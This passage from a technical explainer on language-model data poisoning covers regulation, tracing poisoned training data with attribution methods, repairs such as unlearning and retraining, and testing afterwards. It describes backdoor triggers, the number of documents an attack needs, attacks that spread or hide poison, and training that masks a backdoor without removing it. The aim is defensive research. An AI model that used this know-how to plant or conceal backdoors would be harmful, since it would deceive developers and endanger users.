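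Even a perfect proof of training data would show only which documents the developer used, not whether any were poisoned. It would still help with a re-audit. When someone identifies a poisoned page, a customer could use the proof to check whether a particular model was trained on that page, without relying on the developer's word. An auditor could also confirm that the dataset searched was the one used to train the model.

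### Laws, standards and disclosure

The EU AI Act addresses poisoning most directly in its rules for high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or medical diagnosis. Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data. Providers of general-purpose models must document where their data came from and how they selected it, and must publish a summary of the data. Under the European Commission's 2025 template, the summary lists large public datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains, but not individual documents. Providers of the most powerful models must also conduct adversarial testing and protect the models against cyberattacks. None of these rules explicitly requires a developer to search old data again after a new attack.

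In March 2025, the US standards agency NIST published a new edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, its taxonomy of attacks and mitigations. It gives the field a common vocabulary but imposes no requirements. For web data, it suggests that providers publish hashes and users check their downloads against them. It also notes that finding poison in a very large corpus may be very difficult.

In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published voluntary joint guidance called *AI Data Security*. It asks organisations to record the origin of data in a signed log that nobody can rewrite, verify files with hashes, control access and repeat their risk assessments. It also advises them to clean data before every round of training or fine-tuning. This cleaning would catch old poison in reused data, but it doesn't cover a model that is already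 in use and won't be trained again.

The developers of OLMo and a few other open models publish their training data, so anyone can search it for a new attack. The leading commercial developers usually describe theirs in broad categories, such as public web pages, licensed material and text written by models, and mention that they filter it. They don't generally disclose what fraction of poisoned data their screening catches, how long they keep training data, or whether they have searched it again after a new attack, so customers who want to know have to ask.

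Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market incentives alone will improve this. They want NIST to write voluntary security frameworks for AI systems, and the US government to organise exercises in which private security companies try to poison frontier models. If the companies kept a private list of what they planted, the exercises could also measure how much of it a developer's re-audit finds.

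## Tracing, repairing and checking after poison is found

An investigation can start from the model's behavior or from its training data. For example, a user might report that a coding assistant wrote dangerous code, and the developer then has to find the training documents that caused it. Or a re-audit might find 60 suspicious documents, and the developer has to work out what effect, if any, they had on the model.

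A developer can often work out what to test from the suspicious documents. If each one puts "seven copper kettles" before a passage of Welsh, the developer can prompt the model with that phrase. A developer who kept the training order can also run the same prompts on the checkpoints from just before and just after the documents appeared in training. If nothing changed, there may have been too few documents to have an effect. The developer should still remove them from the stored data, because they might have more effect on the next model.

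Tracing poison back from a model's behaviour is harder, because the cause could be anywhere in the training data. Estimating which documents caused the behaviour is called data attribution.

### Estimating a document's influence

The simplest approach is to search the training data for the words in the bad output. This works when the model has copied a document, but not when the poison is indirect, as in the work of Bouaziz and colleagues.

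A more direct measure of a document's influence is how much the behaviour changes when the developer deletes the document and retrains. Doing this for each of a billion documents would take a billion training runs. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the answer from a single trained model. Let B be the score the model gives the bad answer, and L(z) its error on training document z. If training had given z a little more weight, by an amount α, the score would have changed by about

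ΔB ≈ −α · ∇B · H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where ∇B and ∇L(z) are the gradients of the score and the error. Setting α = −1 estimates the effect of deleting the document. H, the Hessian, records how the gradient of the total training error changes as the weights move. Its inverse accounts for the way the rest of the data would readjust the weights. For a model with 8 billion parameters, H has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

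Gradient-similarity methods leave H out. They estimate what one extra training step on z would do:

ΔB ≈ −η · (∇B · ∇L(z)),

where η is the learning rate. Take a model with two weights, η = 0.1 and ∇B = (3, −1). A document with gradient (−2, 1) would raise the bad answer's score by 0.7, which makes it a suspect. One with gradient (1, 3) wouldn't change the score at all. TracIn, a widely used method from 2020, adds up these products over several checkpoints, so it can also pick up documents that mattered mainly early in training.

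These methods can disagree even without approximation error, because they measure different things. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, used an image classifier simple enough for them to calculate influence accurately. The influence ranking from one training step was almost unrelated to the one from the inverse Hessian. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. A developer investigating a supplier should therefore choose the method before seeing its results, and test it first on poison planted for that purpose.

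### Finding planted poison

The most informative test in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* involved retraining the model as well as ranking its training examples. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, 500 of them poisoned so that a trigger in a particular context produced a wrong answer. Other examples contained the same trigger in a different context, with the right answer, so a method that only looked for the trigger would also flag clean examples. For each attribution method, the researchers deleted the 500 highest-ranked examples and retrained the model. The table gives averages over three runs.

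| What they deleted | Share of the poison deleted | Attack success rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 500 random examples | 10.5% | 80.9% |
| Gradient similarity, using the answer's score | 22.3% | 79.5% |
| TracIn, using the error over the whole response | 50.3% | 56.3% |
| TracIn, using the answer's lead over its closest rival | 74.7% | 5.1% |
| TracIn, using the answer's score | 84.3% | 5.3% |
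| All 500 poisoned examples | 100% | 5.0% |

The choice of B made a large difference. The whole response included an explanation as well as the answer, which probably diluted the signal from the one token the attacker had changed. (The two middle percentages for the whole response hide wide variation between runs.)

Finding three quarters of the poison worked as well as finding all of it, because the roughly 125 remaining poisoned examples were too few to plant this backdoor. Finding that share won't always be enough, since about 32 examples were sufficient to attack one safety classifier. The method also did much worse on Llama-3.1-8B, where TracIn with the answer's score found only 47% of the poison.

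An investigator also needs an example of the bad behaviour that includes the trigger. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.1, TracIn scored 0.87 when given a triggered question with the attacker's answer, but only 0.31 when the question lacked the trigger. A user's report could therefore be of little use if it leaves out the web page or file the agent was reading, since that may contain the trigger.

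Other methods compare a model's internal activity instead of its weight gradients. An earlier paper, *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), introduced RepT, which describes each example by two lists of numbers. One is the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, and the other is how that activity would have to change to produce the first token of the response. RepT then ranks training examples by how closely their descriptions match that of the bad output. In tests on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with 250 poisoned examples among 5,000, at least 99.7% of the 250 top-ranked examples were poisoned. For six established methods, the figure was 4% to 8%, close to the 5% expected from guessing.

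RepT was also fast. In a related test on harmful examples, it took 0.37 hours on a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with a small adapter, compared with 20 hours for influence functions. But the backdoor was easy to trace because every poisoned prompt began with the same two-letter trigger. In the later science test, simply comparing internal activity wrongly picked out many harmless examples containing the trigger. That test didn't include RepT, so it's unclear whether RepT would make the same mistake.

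A language model can help trace poisoned code by comparing what the suspect examples do. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeTracer, which needs only the fine-tuning data and one bad completion. A language model first describes the unsafe behaviour and extracts the dangerous code. Software then finds the 500 training files with the most similar code, and the language model judges whether each file has the same unsafe behaviour.

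With 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones (140 for one of the attacks), CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poison. Each investigation took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33. In one test, it also flagged 40 clean files, so only about a third of the flagged files were poisoned, but there were few enough for a person to check. After the researchers removed the flagged files, the attack success rate was at most 3%. CodeTracer also remained effective when they padded the malicious code or added comments to mislead the judge.

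The method relies on the poison containing roughly the same code as the output, so it wouldn't trace an indirect attack. Gao and colleagues also assume that users report honestly. Someone could invent a bad completion to get a competitor's files removed, so the researchers suggest that a person review reports first.

For larger datasets, *Follow the Gradient* describes a way to compress each example's gradient, using only the model's last four blocks. The method processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors. The researchers tested it on models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code, with secure code for comparison. An insecure example scored higher than a secure one 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model but only 60.4% in a Qwen model, compared with 50% for random guessing.

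At that speed, the same machines could process a billion similar examples in about 44 days, so the main obstacle to tracing pretraining poison is accuracy rather than computing time. If a clean document outranked a poisoned one 13.5% of the time, an average poisoned document in a corpus of a billion would have 135 million clean ones ranked above it.

### When hundreds of documents share the blame

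Deleting one poisoned document from a large batch may change almost nothing, even though the batch caused the whole behaviour. With 50 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000, the formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama experiments predicts an attack success rate of about 86%. Removing one example lowers the predicted rate by only 0.05 percentage points. Removing 25 lowers it to 73%, and removing 40 lowers it to 19%. An investigator who measured the effect of each deletion separately would conclude that none of the 50 mattered.

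This is a problem for methods that rely on poison standing out. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), a defence for models that summarise text, assumes that poisoned examples have unusually high influence and keeps only the top 20% for closer inspection. An attacker who spreads the effect over many examples might keep them below that cutoff. In dilution attacks, the backdoor also depends on clean examples. Deleting those could remove the backdoor too, so they might be mistaken for poisoned ones.

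Investigating whole suppliers instead of single documents helps only if the supplier of the poison acted alone. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) examined a method that removes each supplier's influence in turn and checks whether the bad output goes away. In an idealised setting, the method failed completely if two suppliers had the same poison. Removing either one left the other's copy in place, so the bad output continued and the method identified neither supplier.

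UTrace instead scores each supplier by the gradient similarity of their most suspicious examples, so it doesn't require any one supplier to be essential to the attack. It worked against ten attacks on image, text and malware classifiers. It can also store compressed gradients during training, so developers can still investigate after a supplier has withdrawn the original data. That could help them with the deletion duties described earlier, although they can't read a stored gradient for signs of an attack as they can a document.

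The decisive test is to delete all the suspected examples together and retrain the model. Retraining alone might change the behaviour, so the developer should also retrain with the same number of random examples deleted, as a control. For a pretrained model, the developer might have to run this test on a smaller model. A negative result would then be hard to interpret, because larger models can be easier to backdoor.

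### Comparing repairs

The right repair depends on where the poison entered and how much damage the model could do in the meantime.

| Repair | Computing required | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the released model | Very little | The backdoor is still there |
| Fine-tune against the behaviour | A short training run | The model may hide the behaviour instead of losing it |
| Unlearn the poisoned documents | Often up to a tenth of the original training | Traces remain, or the model gets worse |
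| Return to an earlier checkpoint | All training after that checkpoint | The checkpoint may already contain some poison |
| Retrain from the beginning | The whole training run | Poison that the search missed has another chance to work |

Restricting the model comes first because it takes effect immediately. A developer can block the known trigger, require a person to approve an agent's commands or switch users back to an older model. Blocking the exact trigger isn't enough, since part of a trigger can sometimes set off a backdoor.

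Fine-tuning works much better once the developer knows the trigger and can write examples that oppose the planted behaviour, as with the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Methods for neutralising unknown backdoors could help if the investigation has missed other triggers. But a good result on the original prompts doesn't show that the backdoor is gone, because the training may only have hidden the behaviour, as it did for some models in *Sleeper Agents*.

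### What unlearning has achieved

Unlearning tries to produce the model that would have resulted if the poisoned documents had never been in the training data. Gradient ascent, the simplest method, reverses the usual training step:

new weights = old weights + η · ∇L(z).

This makes document z less probable, but may not undo everything else the model learned from z. It also has no natural stopping point, and running it for too long ruins the model.

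Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions, giving each one every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computing used in the original training. The models were an image classifier and a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to judge film reviews. Some attacks targeted particular inputs, others reduced overall accuracy, and one added faint random noise whose traces the researchers could measure afterwards.

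No method removed all the attacks, and a method's success against one attack gave little indication of whether it would work against another. Continuing to train on the clean data worked fairly well against general damage to the image classifier. With 1,250 poisoned images, it raised accuracy from 69.6% to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for a fully retrained model. Continued training usually failed against the targeted attacks. Gradient ascent did well against targeted poison in the image classifier, but not in GPT-2. Against general damage, it reduced the image classifier's accuracy to chance.

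The usual check for unlearning, which tests whether an outsider can still tell that an example was in the training data, would have missed these failures. Most of the methods did well on it, but the noise test showed that the poison had left traces.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why poison is hard to unlearn, and support them with experiments on simpler models. Poisoned examples moved the weights further than randomly chosen clean ones did, so reversing their effect takes more training. They also moved the weights in directions that clean data hardly affects, which suggests that more clean training would leave the poison's effect in place.

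Those models are small and old, but later work hasn't overturned the result. *MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods on image classifiers, again found that success varied greatly with the attack. One method preserved accuracy when unlearning 2,500 mislabelled images, but not when unlearning 5,000. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) argues that poison is a particularly good test of unlearning because a model can stop reproducing a document while keeping the behaviour it learned from it.

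A developer is also unlikely to find every poisoned example. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* covers this harder case, in which an investigation has identified only a small, representative part of the bad data. Even retraining without those examples may not help if the remaining poison is enough to plant the behaviour.

Unlearning may be worth trying when retraining would take months. Until the unlearned model does as well against the attack as a retrained one, it's safer to treat unlearning as a temporary repair. If the developer trained separate models on separate shards of the data, removing the poison and retraining only the affected models is equivalent to retraining all of them on the clean data, but this saves little when the poison is in every shard.

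### How far back to go

Returning to an earlier checkpoint works best when the poison arrived late. Suppose an attacker placed 250 documents in a pretraining corpus and the developer shuffled the data. The first poisoned document would appear, on average, after

1 / (250 + 1) ≈ 0.4%

of training. Going back to before that point means repeating 99.6% of the run. If the developer saved a checkpoint after every 1% of training, there is a 92% chance that even the first one came too late. Starting again would be simpler.

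If all 250 documents instead came from one source, which the developer used only in the last fifth of training, the checkpoint from just before that stage contains none of this poison. The developer then has to repeat only the last fifth of the run. For a $50 million pretraining run, that would cost $10 million rather than $49.8 million. In either case, the developer has to delete the poisoned documents before resuming and then repeat post-training.

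If the poison was spread evenly through the run, a developer could resume from a checkpoint 40% of the way through and leave out the remaining poisoned documents, but would have to test the result as carefully as any other partial repair. By that point the model would have seen only about 100 of the 250 documents, the number that failed to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' tests. Resuming there would avoid repeating the first 40% of the run. However, those tests covered one simple behaviour, and the 100 documents might still have left traces that later training could strengthen.

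Poison in post-training data is much easier to repair than poison in pretraining data. The developer can return to the pretrained checkpoint, remove the bad examples and repeat the fine-tuning. This repair also has the best experimental support, since deleting most of the poison and retraining removed the backdoor in both the science-question and code experiments. Full retraining is the most reliable repair for pretraining poison, but at frontier scale the developer may have to wait until the next model and restrict the current one until then.

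### Checking that the repair worked

Testers should first repeat the prompts that exposed the problem, then vary them by trying parts of the trigger, rewordings, other positions in the prompt and, for an agent, the same text in files and web pages. They should compare the results with those of a model that never trained on the poison, because the right target is not always zero. The science model retrained without any poison still gave the attacker's answer to 5.0% of the triggered questions.

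If 1,000 triggered prompts produce no bad output, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, by the earlier 3/n rule. At that rate, an agent that encountered the trigger 32 times would have about a 9% chance of showing the behaviour at least once, if the attempts were independent.

The second check is to train a copy of the repaired model a little further on clean data and repeat the tests. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues found in *From Dormant to Deleted* that this can reverse unlearning. After unlearning, their image classifiers were right on about 50% of the examples they were meant to forget. Fine-tuning only on the other examples brought their accuracy on the forgotten ones back to nearly 100%.

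*Red Teaming LLM Unlearning* describes a similar weakness in LUNAR, an unlearning method for language models. LUNAR edits part of one layer so that the model answers "I don't know" to questions about unwanted knowledge. Further reinforcement learning changed the earlier layers so that they bypassed the edit, and the knowledge returned. These experiments concerned forgotten examples and knowledge, not backdoors. However, in one of Hu and colleagues' tests, clean fine-tuning raised a backdoor's average success rate from 1.1% to 16.2%.

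The developer should give a clean model the same extra training as a control. If the behaviour returns only in the repaired model, the repair hid it without removing it. A stricter test is to add a few poisoned examples to the extra training and count how many each model needs to learn the backdoor. If the repaired model needs 5 and the clean one needs 50, some of the original poison's effect probably remains.

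Training a partly randomised copy to imitate the unlearned model can make the forgetting harder to reverse, though this takes more compute. The developer would have to run the same checks on the copy, because it could learn the planted behaviour by imitation.

Removing data can also trigger an attack. In *Hidden Poison*, Di, Douglas and colleagues describe an attacker who adds two sets of examples that nearly cancel each other out. The trained model behaves normally until the developer deletes one set at the attacker's request, which lets the other take effect. Testers should therefore look for new behaviour as well as the old after any removal, even one made for privacy reasons.

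### Checking related models

Repairing one model does not repair others that share its data or weights. The developer needs a list of every model that trained on the poisoned documents, including small research models and classifiers. Each one needs its own test, because a clean result on the smallest model is weak evidence that the largest is clean.

The list should also include anything built from the affected weights, such as fine-tuned, merged and compressed versions. Customers who fine-tuned the model may have made the backdoor stronger or weaker, so the developer should send them the trigger and test prompts. If the weights are public, the developer can only publish a warning and hope it reaches the people who downloaded them.

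Models trained on the affected model's answers are the easiest to overlook. They can pick up a planted preference without sharing that model's weights or training on any of the original poisoned documents, as in phantom transfer. If the affected model wrote fine-tuning data, the developer has to trace where that data went and treat it as suspect.
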